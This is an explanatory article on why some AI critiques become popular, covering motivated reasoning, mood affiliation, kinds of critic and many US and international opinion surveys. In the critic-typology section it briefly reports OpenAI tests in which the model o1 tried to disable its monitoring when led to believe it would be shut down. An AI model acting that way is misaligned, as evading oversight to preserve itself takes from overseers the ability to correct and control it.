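# Public opinion on AI and why some AI critiques become popular

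## What does it mean to say that a critique succeeds by agreeing with its audience?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with thinking, such as writing, answering questions or recognising a face. Most current arguments about it concern generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Public opinion on AI is what people in general think about whether these systems work, what harm they do and who profits from them. Newsletters, podcasts and newspaper columns carry a large amount of commentary on AI, and a few of its critics have become well known through them. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and publicist, has argued since March 2024 that AI is a financial bubble. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (April 2026), he has a reported 80,000 subscribers.

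One explanation for that kind of success is that the critic agrees with the audience. People who already dislike or doubt AI want an argument for their view, and the critic provides one. After reading many forum discussions of Ed Zitron's work, the programmer Dan Luu wrote in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) that readers who are angry about AI can cite a man who shares their anger and has "numbers on his side". Luu suspects that few of them work through the numbers.

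The explanation combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People already hold views about AI before they meet a particular critic.
2. They pick commentary that matches those views.
3. They judge matching commentary more leniently than commentary from the other side.
4. Critics who supply matching commentary gain reach because they supply it.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. For example, a person may hate AI and never read about it, or may read only critics they agree with and still notice those critics' mistakes.

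### The views people start with

Surveys can help show whether a critique's readers already held its opinion before they read it. It would support this claim if people who follow no AI commentators gave much the same answers from month to month and could trace their opinion to something in their own lives. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that many people resent AI because employers make them use it and technology companies push it into products unasked. These people have a view, and some evidence for it, before they read any critic. It would count against the claim if answers changed with the wording of the question, or if people became hostile only after reading a critic, since the critic would then be creating the opinion.

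A survey about AI alone could also miss the views that lead people to agree with a critique. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychological research, discusses a distinction between surface attitudes, which concern a specific topic, and attitude roots, the broader worldviews and identities beneath them. A person with no opinion on language models may have a firmly negative opinion of large corporations, and would then readily agree with a critic who attacks AI companies. According to the review, though, attitude roots are an unreliable guide to what an individual thinks. Some conservatives strongly favour climate policies, for example, and some liberals oppose them.

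### Choosing and judging

Psychologists have several overlapping names for the ways existing views affect what people read and believe. The broadest is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. A manager who thinks chatbots make staff careless may remember the colleague who pasted in a wrong answer and forget the one who used a chatbot to save a day's work. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stressed that people usually do this unwittingly, and do it even when they have nothing at stake. In a task devised by Peter Wason, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested the guess only with more even numbers. If the true rule was any rising sequence, every test came back positive and they never learned that they were wrong.

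Selective exposure means that people choose to read, watch or follow material that agrees with them. For example, a translator worried about losing work subscribes to a newsletter that calls machine translation overrated and skips the one from an AI company. The best evidence would come from measuring people's opinions first and then recording what they choose from sources whose positions they know. A like-minded readership is much weaker evidence, since the critic may have persuaded those readers after they arrived. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people prefer information that agrees with them on average, with wide variation between studies. They also report that some people seek out hostile material to monitor it or explain it away, so even a record of people reading their opponents is ambiguous.

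Biased assimilation is readers' tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports their existing view. In the classic account, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions take confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically. For example, a reader who doubts AI might accept a poor result from a trial of a coding assistant but look for flaws in a good one. The effect may come as much from harshness toward contrary evidence as from leniency toward confirming evidence. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then rated them weaker.

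*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, by Taber and Lodge, reports experiments on how people choose and judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. When free to choose, participants sought out sources that shared their views. They also argued against opposing material and accepted supportive material uncritically. The experiments measured choosing and judging separately, and the results could differ for AI. Someone who receives a Zitron essay from a friend has not chosen it, but may still judge it leniently.

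To test for lenient judging, a researcher can give two groups the same study of AI with the result reversed for one of them. If readers rate the method higher when they agree with the result, they are judging by agreement. Growing disagreement after both sides read the same evidence should not count as a sign of lenient judging. Lord and colleagues gave the same mixed set of studies to people who believed the death penalty deters crime and people who didn't, and each side came away more convinced. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that this can also happen to people who evaluate evidence without bias, so two camps that come to disagree more about AI may both be reasoning properly.

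Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. For example, an investor with shares in a chip maker wants the AI boom to last, and so finds grounds to dismiss a report of weak demand. Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that seems likely to persuade a neutral observer. A reader who hopes AI will fail but knows little about accounting or computer science has trouble doing this alone, and a critic who presents detailed figures can supply the justification.

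Wishes are hard to separate from beliefs, however. An illustrator may both hope and expect that image generators will fail, and either would make a sceptical article look good. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the method of a fictitious study, some of them knowing its results and some not. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues call such designs a first step, because wanting something may lead people to believe it, or the reverse.

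Researchers disagree about how confirmation bias relates to motivated reasoning. Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias includes cases without any motive, whereas Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, treat it as a type of motivated reasoning. In their model, a person weighs the value of a belief against how far they would have to shift their current beliefs to adopt it. The model measures this shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Simulated agents that make this trade-off show confirmation bias and polarisation without any special flaw in their reasoning. The value of a belief includes its social consequences, so praising AI has a social downside for a person whose friends all despise it.

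### From agreement to reach

Even if readers behave in all these ways, agreement may not be what makes a critic popular. Testing this would require comparing critics of similar skill and output who differ in how far they please an audience, or comparing one critic's popularity before and after moving closer to what readers wanted. Luu's essay contains two informal comparisons, and neither supports the simple version of the explanation. The writer whitequark, whom Luu considers a much better reasoner against AI than Zitron, has a far smaller audience. Both oppose AI, so agreement with people who dislike it cannot explain the difference in audience size. Luu also guesses, without audience figures, that Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models in a style Luu calls the opposite of clickbait, has more readers among programmers than Zitron does. Luu grants that Willison could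 never win a mass following like Zitron's.

Other explanations fit these cases about as well. Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, thinks people gain followings by taking positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt", whichever side they favour. Readers may also be drawn more by a feeling than by an argument. A Longreads (2025) passage on Wired's profile of Zitron describes the "promise of some great comeuppance" for the technology industry, made to an audience that sees little justice elsewhere.

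Some critics deny that criticism benefits the critic at all. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* describes sceptics whom the press and industry exclude from the debate, and some whose careers suffer badly. The newsletter is on the critics' side, and a critic can lose standing among colleagues while gaining it with the public. Still, a fair test of whether critiques succeed by agreeing with their audience has to include critics who told readers hostile to AI what they wanted to hear and remained obscure.

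### Mood affiliation

The economist Tyler Cowen coined the term "mood affiliation" in March 2011, while answering a reader's question about ethics in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-ethics, realism, and intuitionism* (2011). Cowen believes that moral truths are objective but that people are poor at detecting them, and he had noticed that few people hold both views. Those who think ethics is objective tend to issue detailed moral verdicts, and those who are unsure tend towards relativism, though logic requires neither. His explanation was that people are "first choosing a mood or attitude" and then finding views to match. In debates on economic growth, he added, the mood is often simply optimism or pessimism, and opinions that should be independent of one another follow from it. A second post that month, Marginal Revolution's *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011), gave four examples, including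 people who dismiss well-grounded reports of particular environmental problems because they know that air and water have become cleaner.

Confirmation bias protects a belief that someone already holds, while mood affiliation would explain how the person came to hold a whole set of beliefs, including some that fit together badly. The Argument describes an AI case in which Zitron holds that companies are building far more computing capacity than they will be able to sell, and also that much of the promised construction is not happening. He counts both points against the industry, even though a shortfall in construction should shrink the glut. The example is a good one, but it concerns a writer's habits, and readers may accept one point without the other.

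The economist David Henderson (Econlib, 2019) accepted that Cowen had found a real fallacy but objected to how Cowen described it. He argued that people seldom choose their moods, which arise from their views and from real or perceived facts. If Krugman is right about where resentment of AI comes from, hostility to AI may often be a conclusion people drew from experience. To learn whether the attitude or the beliefs came first, researchers would have to measure both at several points in time.

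### Kinds of critic

Critics of AI object to different things. Capability sceptics think AI does much less, or will improve much less, than its makers claim. Harm critics object to its effects on work, art, privacy, the environment or the distribution of power. Catastrophe warners think it may become powerful enough to cause a disaster that affects all of humanity.

The capability sceptic and the catastrophe warner make conflicting claims, since an AI too weak to justify its cost would hardly be a reason to worry about catastrophe. In the summer of 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", a forecast that later models proved wrong. That December the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, divided critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and sided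 with the second group. He cited OpenAI's tests of its model o1, which tried to disable monitoring 5% of the time when testers led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down. The result gave Newton pause, though he saw no reason to panic.

People who criticize AI as harmful can disagree about whether it works. An artist whose work a company copied without permission has a complaint whether or not the resulting product is any good, but a teacher who fears that students will stop thinking for themselves must assume that the product works.

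Benjamin Riley, who considers himself a sceptic and Marcus a friend, thought Newton's division was too crude. He replied the following week with a longer list in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. The table shows his nine entries and the nearest of the three kinds for each.

| Riley's entry, with examples | Central view | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists (Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet) | Language models match patterns well but reason and generalise poorly | Capability sceptic, though many expect progress by other methods |
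| Neuroscientists and linguists (Ev Fedorenko) | Skill with language does not amount to understanding it | Capability sceptic on one point |
| Critics of AI art and literature (Ted Chiang) | Art expresses something essential to being human | Harm critic |
| Education sceptics (Audrey Watters) | AI lets students avoid the effort that learning requires | Harm critic |
| Scholars close to DAIR, a research institute (Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender) | Technology has often served oppression, and AI continues the history | Harm critic |
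| "Neo-Luddite" commentators (Zitron, Brian Merchant) | The business is bad for workers and may soon collapse | Harm critic and capability sceptic |
| The "Princeton School" (Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor) | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, and will not kill everyone | Harm critic who rejects catastrophe |
| Technical sceptics (Willison) | It is worth finding out exactly what the systems can and cannot do | None fits well |
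| Gary Marcus | Scientific, economic and social objections together | Capability sceptic and harm critic |

Riley asked whether the members of each group think AI is fake or worthless. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, and he dropped the question for Marcus. His list includes a group that argues against people who warn of catastrophe, but it leaves out those people themselves. Riley also admits to omitting critics concerned with the environment, privacy, medicine, the military and other issues. Willison (2024) thought his own placement "sounds right". The three kinds are therefore a simplification, useful mainly because they separate claims that cannot all be true of the same machine.

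A reader who commented on The Argument's article saw a very large audience wanting confirmation that AI is "useless and/or fraudulent and/or unethical". One test for mood affiliation is whether the same people applaud both the critic who calls AI useless and the one who calls it unstoppable. If they do, mood is a plausible reason. A comment thread that contains both opinions doesn't show this, because different people may have written them.

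### Popularity and truth

Why a critique is popular is a separate question from whether it is true. Some people wrongly take a large following as a sign that the critic must be right, and others wrongly dismiss a claim because its believers are angry. The Argument's writer thinks Zitron is wrong on most points but says his argument about excess capacity might well be true. If it is, a reader who accepts it out of dislike for technology companies holds a true belief for a poor reason. The writer Anil Dash, whom Willison (2025) quotes, agrees with the substance of nearly every common critique of AI and objects only to people competing to phrase them most scathingly.

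A finding of bias also doesn't show that readers are wrong. Hutmacher and colleagues present the case that examining unwelcome claims more strictly can be rational. A programmer who uses coding agents every day and reads that they accomplish nothing has good reason to suspect an error before finding one. This defence works only if the original view rests on sound evidence, so it doesn't apply to someone who formed the view by reading one side.

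The mood of a critic's supporters may also be slight evidence of whether the critic is right. In Bet On It's *The Meaning of Mood*, the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Cowen that some moods are signs of error and others of accuracy. He argued that a reasonable person who became convinced that fossil fuels were a grave danger would feel sorrow, since the world depends on them, and that campaigners who show none deserve some suspicion. He added that anyone able to check the facts should do so and ignore the moods. By that standard, supporters' desire to see the AI industry get what it deserves is a reason to check Zitron's figures carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI companies can repay their investors.

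The same caution applies to this explanation, because people who like AI have a motive to believe that its critics merely flatter angry people. They may accept the explanation with as little scrutiny as Zitron's readers give his numbers.

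## What do surveys find that people think about AI?

Hostile commentary on AI has an audience in the United States. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), written for the statistics site Our World in Data, compares five American surveys from 2026 and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. It uses several surveys because a small change in wording can shift the answers a good deal.

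All five pollsters used probability samples, meaning they picked people at random instead of taking volunteers. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other four surveyed online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by post: Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026).

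| Survey | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question, shortened | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup with Bentley | 4–11 May, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
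| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | In your day-to-day life, will AI do more good than harm or more harm than good? | 55% | No such option | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Over the next 10 years, will AI's impact on the US be positive, negative or equal? | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | No such option | 42% |

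The size of the negative lead depends on whether people can answer "both equally". In the three surveys that offered a middle answer, 35% to 52% of people chose it and no more than 18% gave a positive answer. When people had to pick a side, the positive shares were 34% and 42%. Negative opinion leads by more than five to one in Pew's survey, but by about four to three in the October poll.

Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI does more harm or good, but only Gallup offered "equal" as an answer. The negative share was 16 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll and the positive share 25 points higher, so many of the people who say "equal" may lean slightly towards AI. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac asked about the respondent's own daily life, and people are usually more positive about that than about society.

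Strong opinions about AI lean negative much more than mild ones do. In the October poll, 17% of American adults called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. That 17% is tens of millions of people, and a critic with 80,000 subscribers needs only a tiny fraction of them. So the explanation's first claim, that people hold views a critic can appeal to, can be true even if the public as a whole doesn't hate AI.

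### How opinion has moved since 2021

Pew has the longest record of public opinion on AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's results for each year, including the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
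|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Nearly all of that change happened between 2022 and 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's public release. Since then the concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52%. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so such small movements may be due to chance. The 2021 question was slightly different, as Roser notes. It began with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

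The overall share of people worried about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023, at about half the country, but the worried group is now younger. Over that period, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's surveys show Americans' views of AI improving and then worsening. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27%. A critic who wrote in 2025 that the public was turning against AI could have cited the level of concern in Pew's surveys, but not Gallup's trend.

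Opinion also worsened in Quinnipiac University's polls, where the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase in negative views may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, but the polls questioned different people each time and can't show whose views changed.

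Opinion did not continue to worsen through the summer. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country in February and March 2026, and 39% did in June and July, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. This is some evidence of improvement, but people remember their earlier opinions poorly, and these figures leave out everyone whose opinion got worse.

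### Who is negative

In the US, Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about it, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found the parties nearly level by June 2025, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned. A Pew report from September 2026, cited by Roser, puts Democrats at 56% and Republicans almost unchanged at 49%.

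The reversal is larger on regulation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A new president had taken office in between, and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. That can't be the whole reason, because doubt about AI companies also rose among Democrats, from 59% to 65%, and fell among Republicans, from 60% to 53%. People's views of AI seem to be becoming tied to their wider political loyalties, the kind of attitude root that Hutmacher and colleagues describe.

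AI divides Americans less neatly by party than many political issues do. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 63% of Democrats and 58% of independents think AI is bad for society, while Republicans split 51% to 47% in its favour. Critics of AI can therefore find readers in both parties, though more easily among Democrats.

Young people are more hostile to AI than older people on some survey questions but not on others. In the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% two years earlier. But in Pew's survey, people over 65 were the most concerned, and in Quinnipiac's, views on AI's harm in daily life differed little by generation. The only consistent finding across the surveys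 is that young adults are no longer the age group most hopeful about AI.

Differences by sex and income are clearer. Among women, 61% told Quinnipiac University that AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 26% said it will do more good. Among men, 49% said more harm and 42% said more good. On health care, men expected more good than harm by 51% to 36%, while women expected more harm than good by 53% to 35%. People without a four-year degree were somewhat more negative than graduates, at 58% to 51%. Households with more than $200,000 a year were the only income group to expect more good than harm. Fox News (2026) found a similar pattern in an April poll of registered voters. In that poll, 54% of those in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, and 60% of women without a college degree viewed it unfavourably.

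People who say they know a lot about AI have stronger feelings about it in both directions. In a Quinnipiac poll, 12% of those who said they know a great deal about AI were very excited about it and 50% were very concerned, compared with 3% and 31% of those who said they know hardly anything. But people who said they know hardly anything were the most likely to expect AI to do more harm than good, at 61%. People evidently don't need to know much about AI to be hostile to it, which somewhat supports the view that many dislike it before they read a critic, though they may have picked up the opinion from the news or from friends.

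### What people worry about

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, split across its first two surveys of 2026. People were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). Gottfried and colleagues likewise found that 71% of Americans think AI will make their personal information less secure, while 3% think it will make that information more secure.

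Most people expect AI to reduce employment, regardless of the time period pollsters ask about. Pew found that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expect fewer jobs over the next 10 years. Quinnipiac, which didn't specify a period, found that 70% expect fewer jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. Only 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Reuters/Ipsos asked a broader question in June, and 53% said they worry AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work (Konduparty, 2026). Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor of business analytics, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher labour market than to imagine it hurting them.

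Many Americans expect AI to reduce jobs and also distrust the information it gives. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. This group and the 70% who expect fewer jobs must overlap by at least 46% of the sample. The two opinions can be consistent, since an employer may replace a good worker with a cheap machine that does the work badly. The same reader can therefore agree with both a capability sceptic who calls AI unreliable and a harm critic who says it will destroy jobs.

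People who warn of an AI catastrophe have a possible audience too, though estimates of its size depend on the survey question. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. People can be concerned about something they think very unlikely, so this may not mean that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk, as Roser concludes. In the October poll, 33% rated the risk of human extinction from AI as high. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%), according to ABC News.

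Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Gottfried and colleagues put the figure at 63% in February 2026, while 2% said it was developing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from a September poll for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view.

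The most striking recent change is growing opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to new local ones rose from 49% to 61% between late winter and summer 2026, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and on average those people became more opposed, so a change in who answered cannot explain the rise. Their view of AI's overall impact on the country hardly changed over the same period. The people who use AI most were about as opposed to a local data centre as everyone else. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Someone who wants cheaper electricity may agree with a critic of data centres without having any opinion of language models.

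Opinion also varies with the task, so a single question about AI in general averages over different views. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of Americans are uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% are comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. Most also want a person to review what it does.

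### Using AI while disapproving of it

AI use has grown while opinion has stayed poor or worsened. In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they use one every day. The comparison with 2024 isn't exact, because Pew changed the question in between. Quinnipiac University found that the share who say they have never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in a year. In the Annenberg surveys, however, the share who had not used AI in the past month was 16% in late winter and 21% in summer, so the growth may not be steady.

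AI's users and its critics seem to be partly different people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its sample by how often people had used AI in the past month. Among those who had not used it, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country and 9% expected a positive one. Among heavy users, 29% expected a negative impact and 29% a positive one. But that means heavy users were not especially enthusiastic either, and young adults use AI more than old people do while expecting worse from it. The figures also don't show whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who dislike it avoid it.

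Half of Americans use AI for research, but only 21% trust its information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees a contradiction here and says Americans are adopting AI with "deep hesitation". The two figures are compatible if people check what a chatbot tells them, or use it where a mistake would not matter much.

A better explanation is that people judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked about the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt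 it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users say chatbots help their productivity. A student may be glad of AI's help with an essay and still think that students in general will learn less because of it.

Paul Krugman's claim that people resent AI because employers make them use it has less support in surveys. If resentment came mainly from use at work, people in jobs with more AI should be more hostile. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their job, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers, but fewer white-collar workers expected it to do more harm than good in daily life (50%, compared with 59%). Only 21% of employed people in Generation Z, the youngest in the poll, used AI at work, fewer than in any other generation, yet they were the most pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac did not ask whether employers had required the use, and some people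 who are made to use AI no doubt dislike it for that reason. Krugman's other complaint, that companies add AI to products unasked, may apply more widely. Sixty per cent of Americans read the AI summaries above search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and many of them presumably never asked for one.

### Other countries

Not all countries share Americans' mood about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighs concern overall, although worry is high in Western countries. In 34 of the 37, more adults had positive feelings than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

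For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries the same question it uses in the United States. Across countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned, as IT-Online reported. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

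Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports growing concern in some of them. Fear of job losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Gallup's and Pew's results can both be right because they covered different sets of countries and asked different questions. People may also feel hopeful about AI overall and still expect it to eliminate jobs, in the same way that many Americans expect it to help medicine but harm privacy.

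Views on AI vary far more among people in the same country than between countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed surveys from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, whose members all ask the same questions. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, and 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers, so describing whole nations as hopeful or fearful hides most of it.

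In the same data, the Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions that Bautista and colleagues examined, while wealthy Japan and South Korea were relatively comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. This suggests that worry about AI is not confined to rich Western countries. The surveys are from the programme's 2024 round, and opinion may have changed since.

### Why opt-in polls mislead

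Anyone can join an opt-in panel, so the people who do may differ from those who don't. Roser left such polls out of the comparison and gives an extreme example of how they can mislead. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of the Americans under 30 who took part agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% agreed.

Polls of people who sign up to answer questions online need particular caution when the subject is AI, because these people are probably more at ease with technology than people who don't sign up. Pollsters weight their results, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. CBS News (2026) ran a poll in May with YouGov, whose panel anyone may join, and weighted it by gender, age, race, education and vote in 2024. If panel members are keener on technology than other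 people of the same age and education, that weighting will not remove the difference.

The results differ from those of probability samples. In the CBS poll, 18% said AI would increase the number of jobs, compared with 7% in Quinnipiac's poll two months earlier. Neither question specified a time period. The age pattern was also reversed, with younger people less likely than older ones to expect job losses in the CBS poll but the most likely to expect them in Quinnipiac's. The way YouGov finds its respondents may not be the only cause, since people may also answer differently when talking to an interviewer than when filling in a form.

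A favourable poll published in July is harder to reconcile with the rest. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a HarrisX poll in which 56% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in late February and early March, 26% were favourable and 46% negative (The Washington Times, 2026). A missing middle option cannot explain the difference, because even if everyone in the remaining 28% of NBC's sample had leaned towards AI, the favourable share would have reached only 54%. The polls must also differ in some other way, such as the sample, the date or the preceding questions. People who like or dislike AI could each cite a poll that supports their view, but the agreement among the five probability surveys is a reason to trust the negative result more.

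An opt-in poll can still get a comparison between groups right. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. Probability surveys find the same order among the parties, though YouGov's exact figures may be off.

### How firm are these opinions?

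People often answer poll questions about things they have hardly considered. A good way to check for this is to ask the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64 between their earlier and later answers about AI's expected impact on the country. A correlation of 0 would mean that the earlier answers were no guide to the later ones, and 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else.

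People's opinions of AI were moderately stable. They lasted about as well as habits of using AI, since the correlation for how often people had used it in the past month was 0.66. The figure for opinions probably overstates their stability a little, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people and seems to leave out those who answered "not sure". Still, it suggests that most Americans have at least a settled leaning, which a critic could confirm or try to change. The survey does not show whether people who never read about AI are as consistent as those who do.

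On narrower questions, many people have no opinion. When Quinnipiac University asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. In the Annenberg surveys, 30% were unsure how AI would affect competition with China, and 26% were unsure how it would affect household utility bills. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports that Pew described seven cases in which people find out that AI was involved in something, such as a song or a speech. Reactions leaned negative in all seven, but many people had no opinion. Critics who write about such matters may be giving readers a new opinion that fits their existing general attitude.

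### How much AI matters to voters

People who dislike AI don't necessarily vote based on it. About eight in ten Americans say that protecting workers and keeping AI under human control should be high priorities in the government's approach to AI, according to Labow. But that result compares goals within AI policy, and people could call all of them important, so it doesn't show how AI ranks against prices, health care or immigration when people choose a candidate.

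Many voters trust neither party to handle AI. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked which party would do a better job on 13 issues. On AI, 26% said the Democrats, 19% the Republicans, 6% both equally and 49% neither. The share choosing neither was higher for AI than for any other issue. Corruption in government came next at 41%, and the cost of living was at 34%. In the September poll that Labow reports, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

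The wording of the question matters here as much as it did for opinions of AI itself. When Fox News asked voters which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so almost everyone picked a party. When people can decline to choose, close to half of Americans do. Some of them distrust both parties, and others may not know what either proposes to do about AI.

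## Do people choose AI commentary that agrees with them?

Many Americans dislike or distrust AI, so its critics have plenty of potential readers. But this can explain why some critiques become popular only if those people also choose commentary that matches their views. In studies of other subjects, people moderately prefer material they agree with. Supporters and opponents of AI gather in separate places online, but researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that lets people choose between favourable and critical articles about AI.

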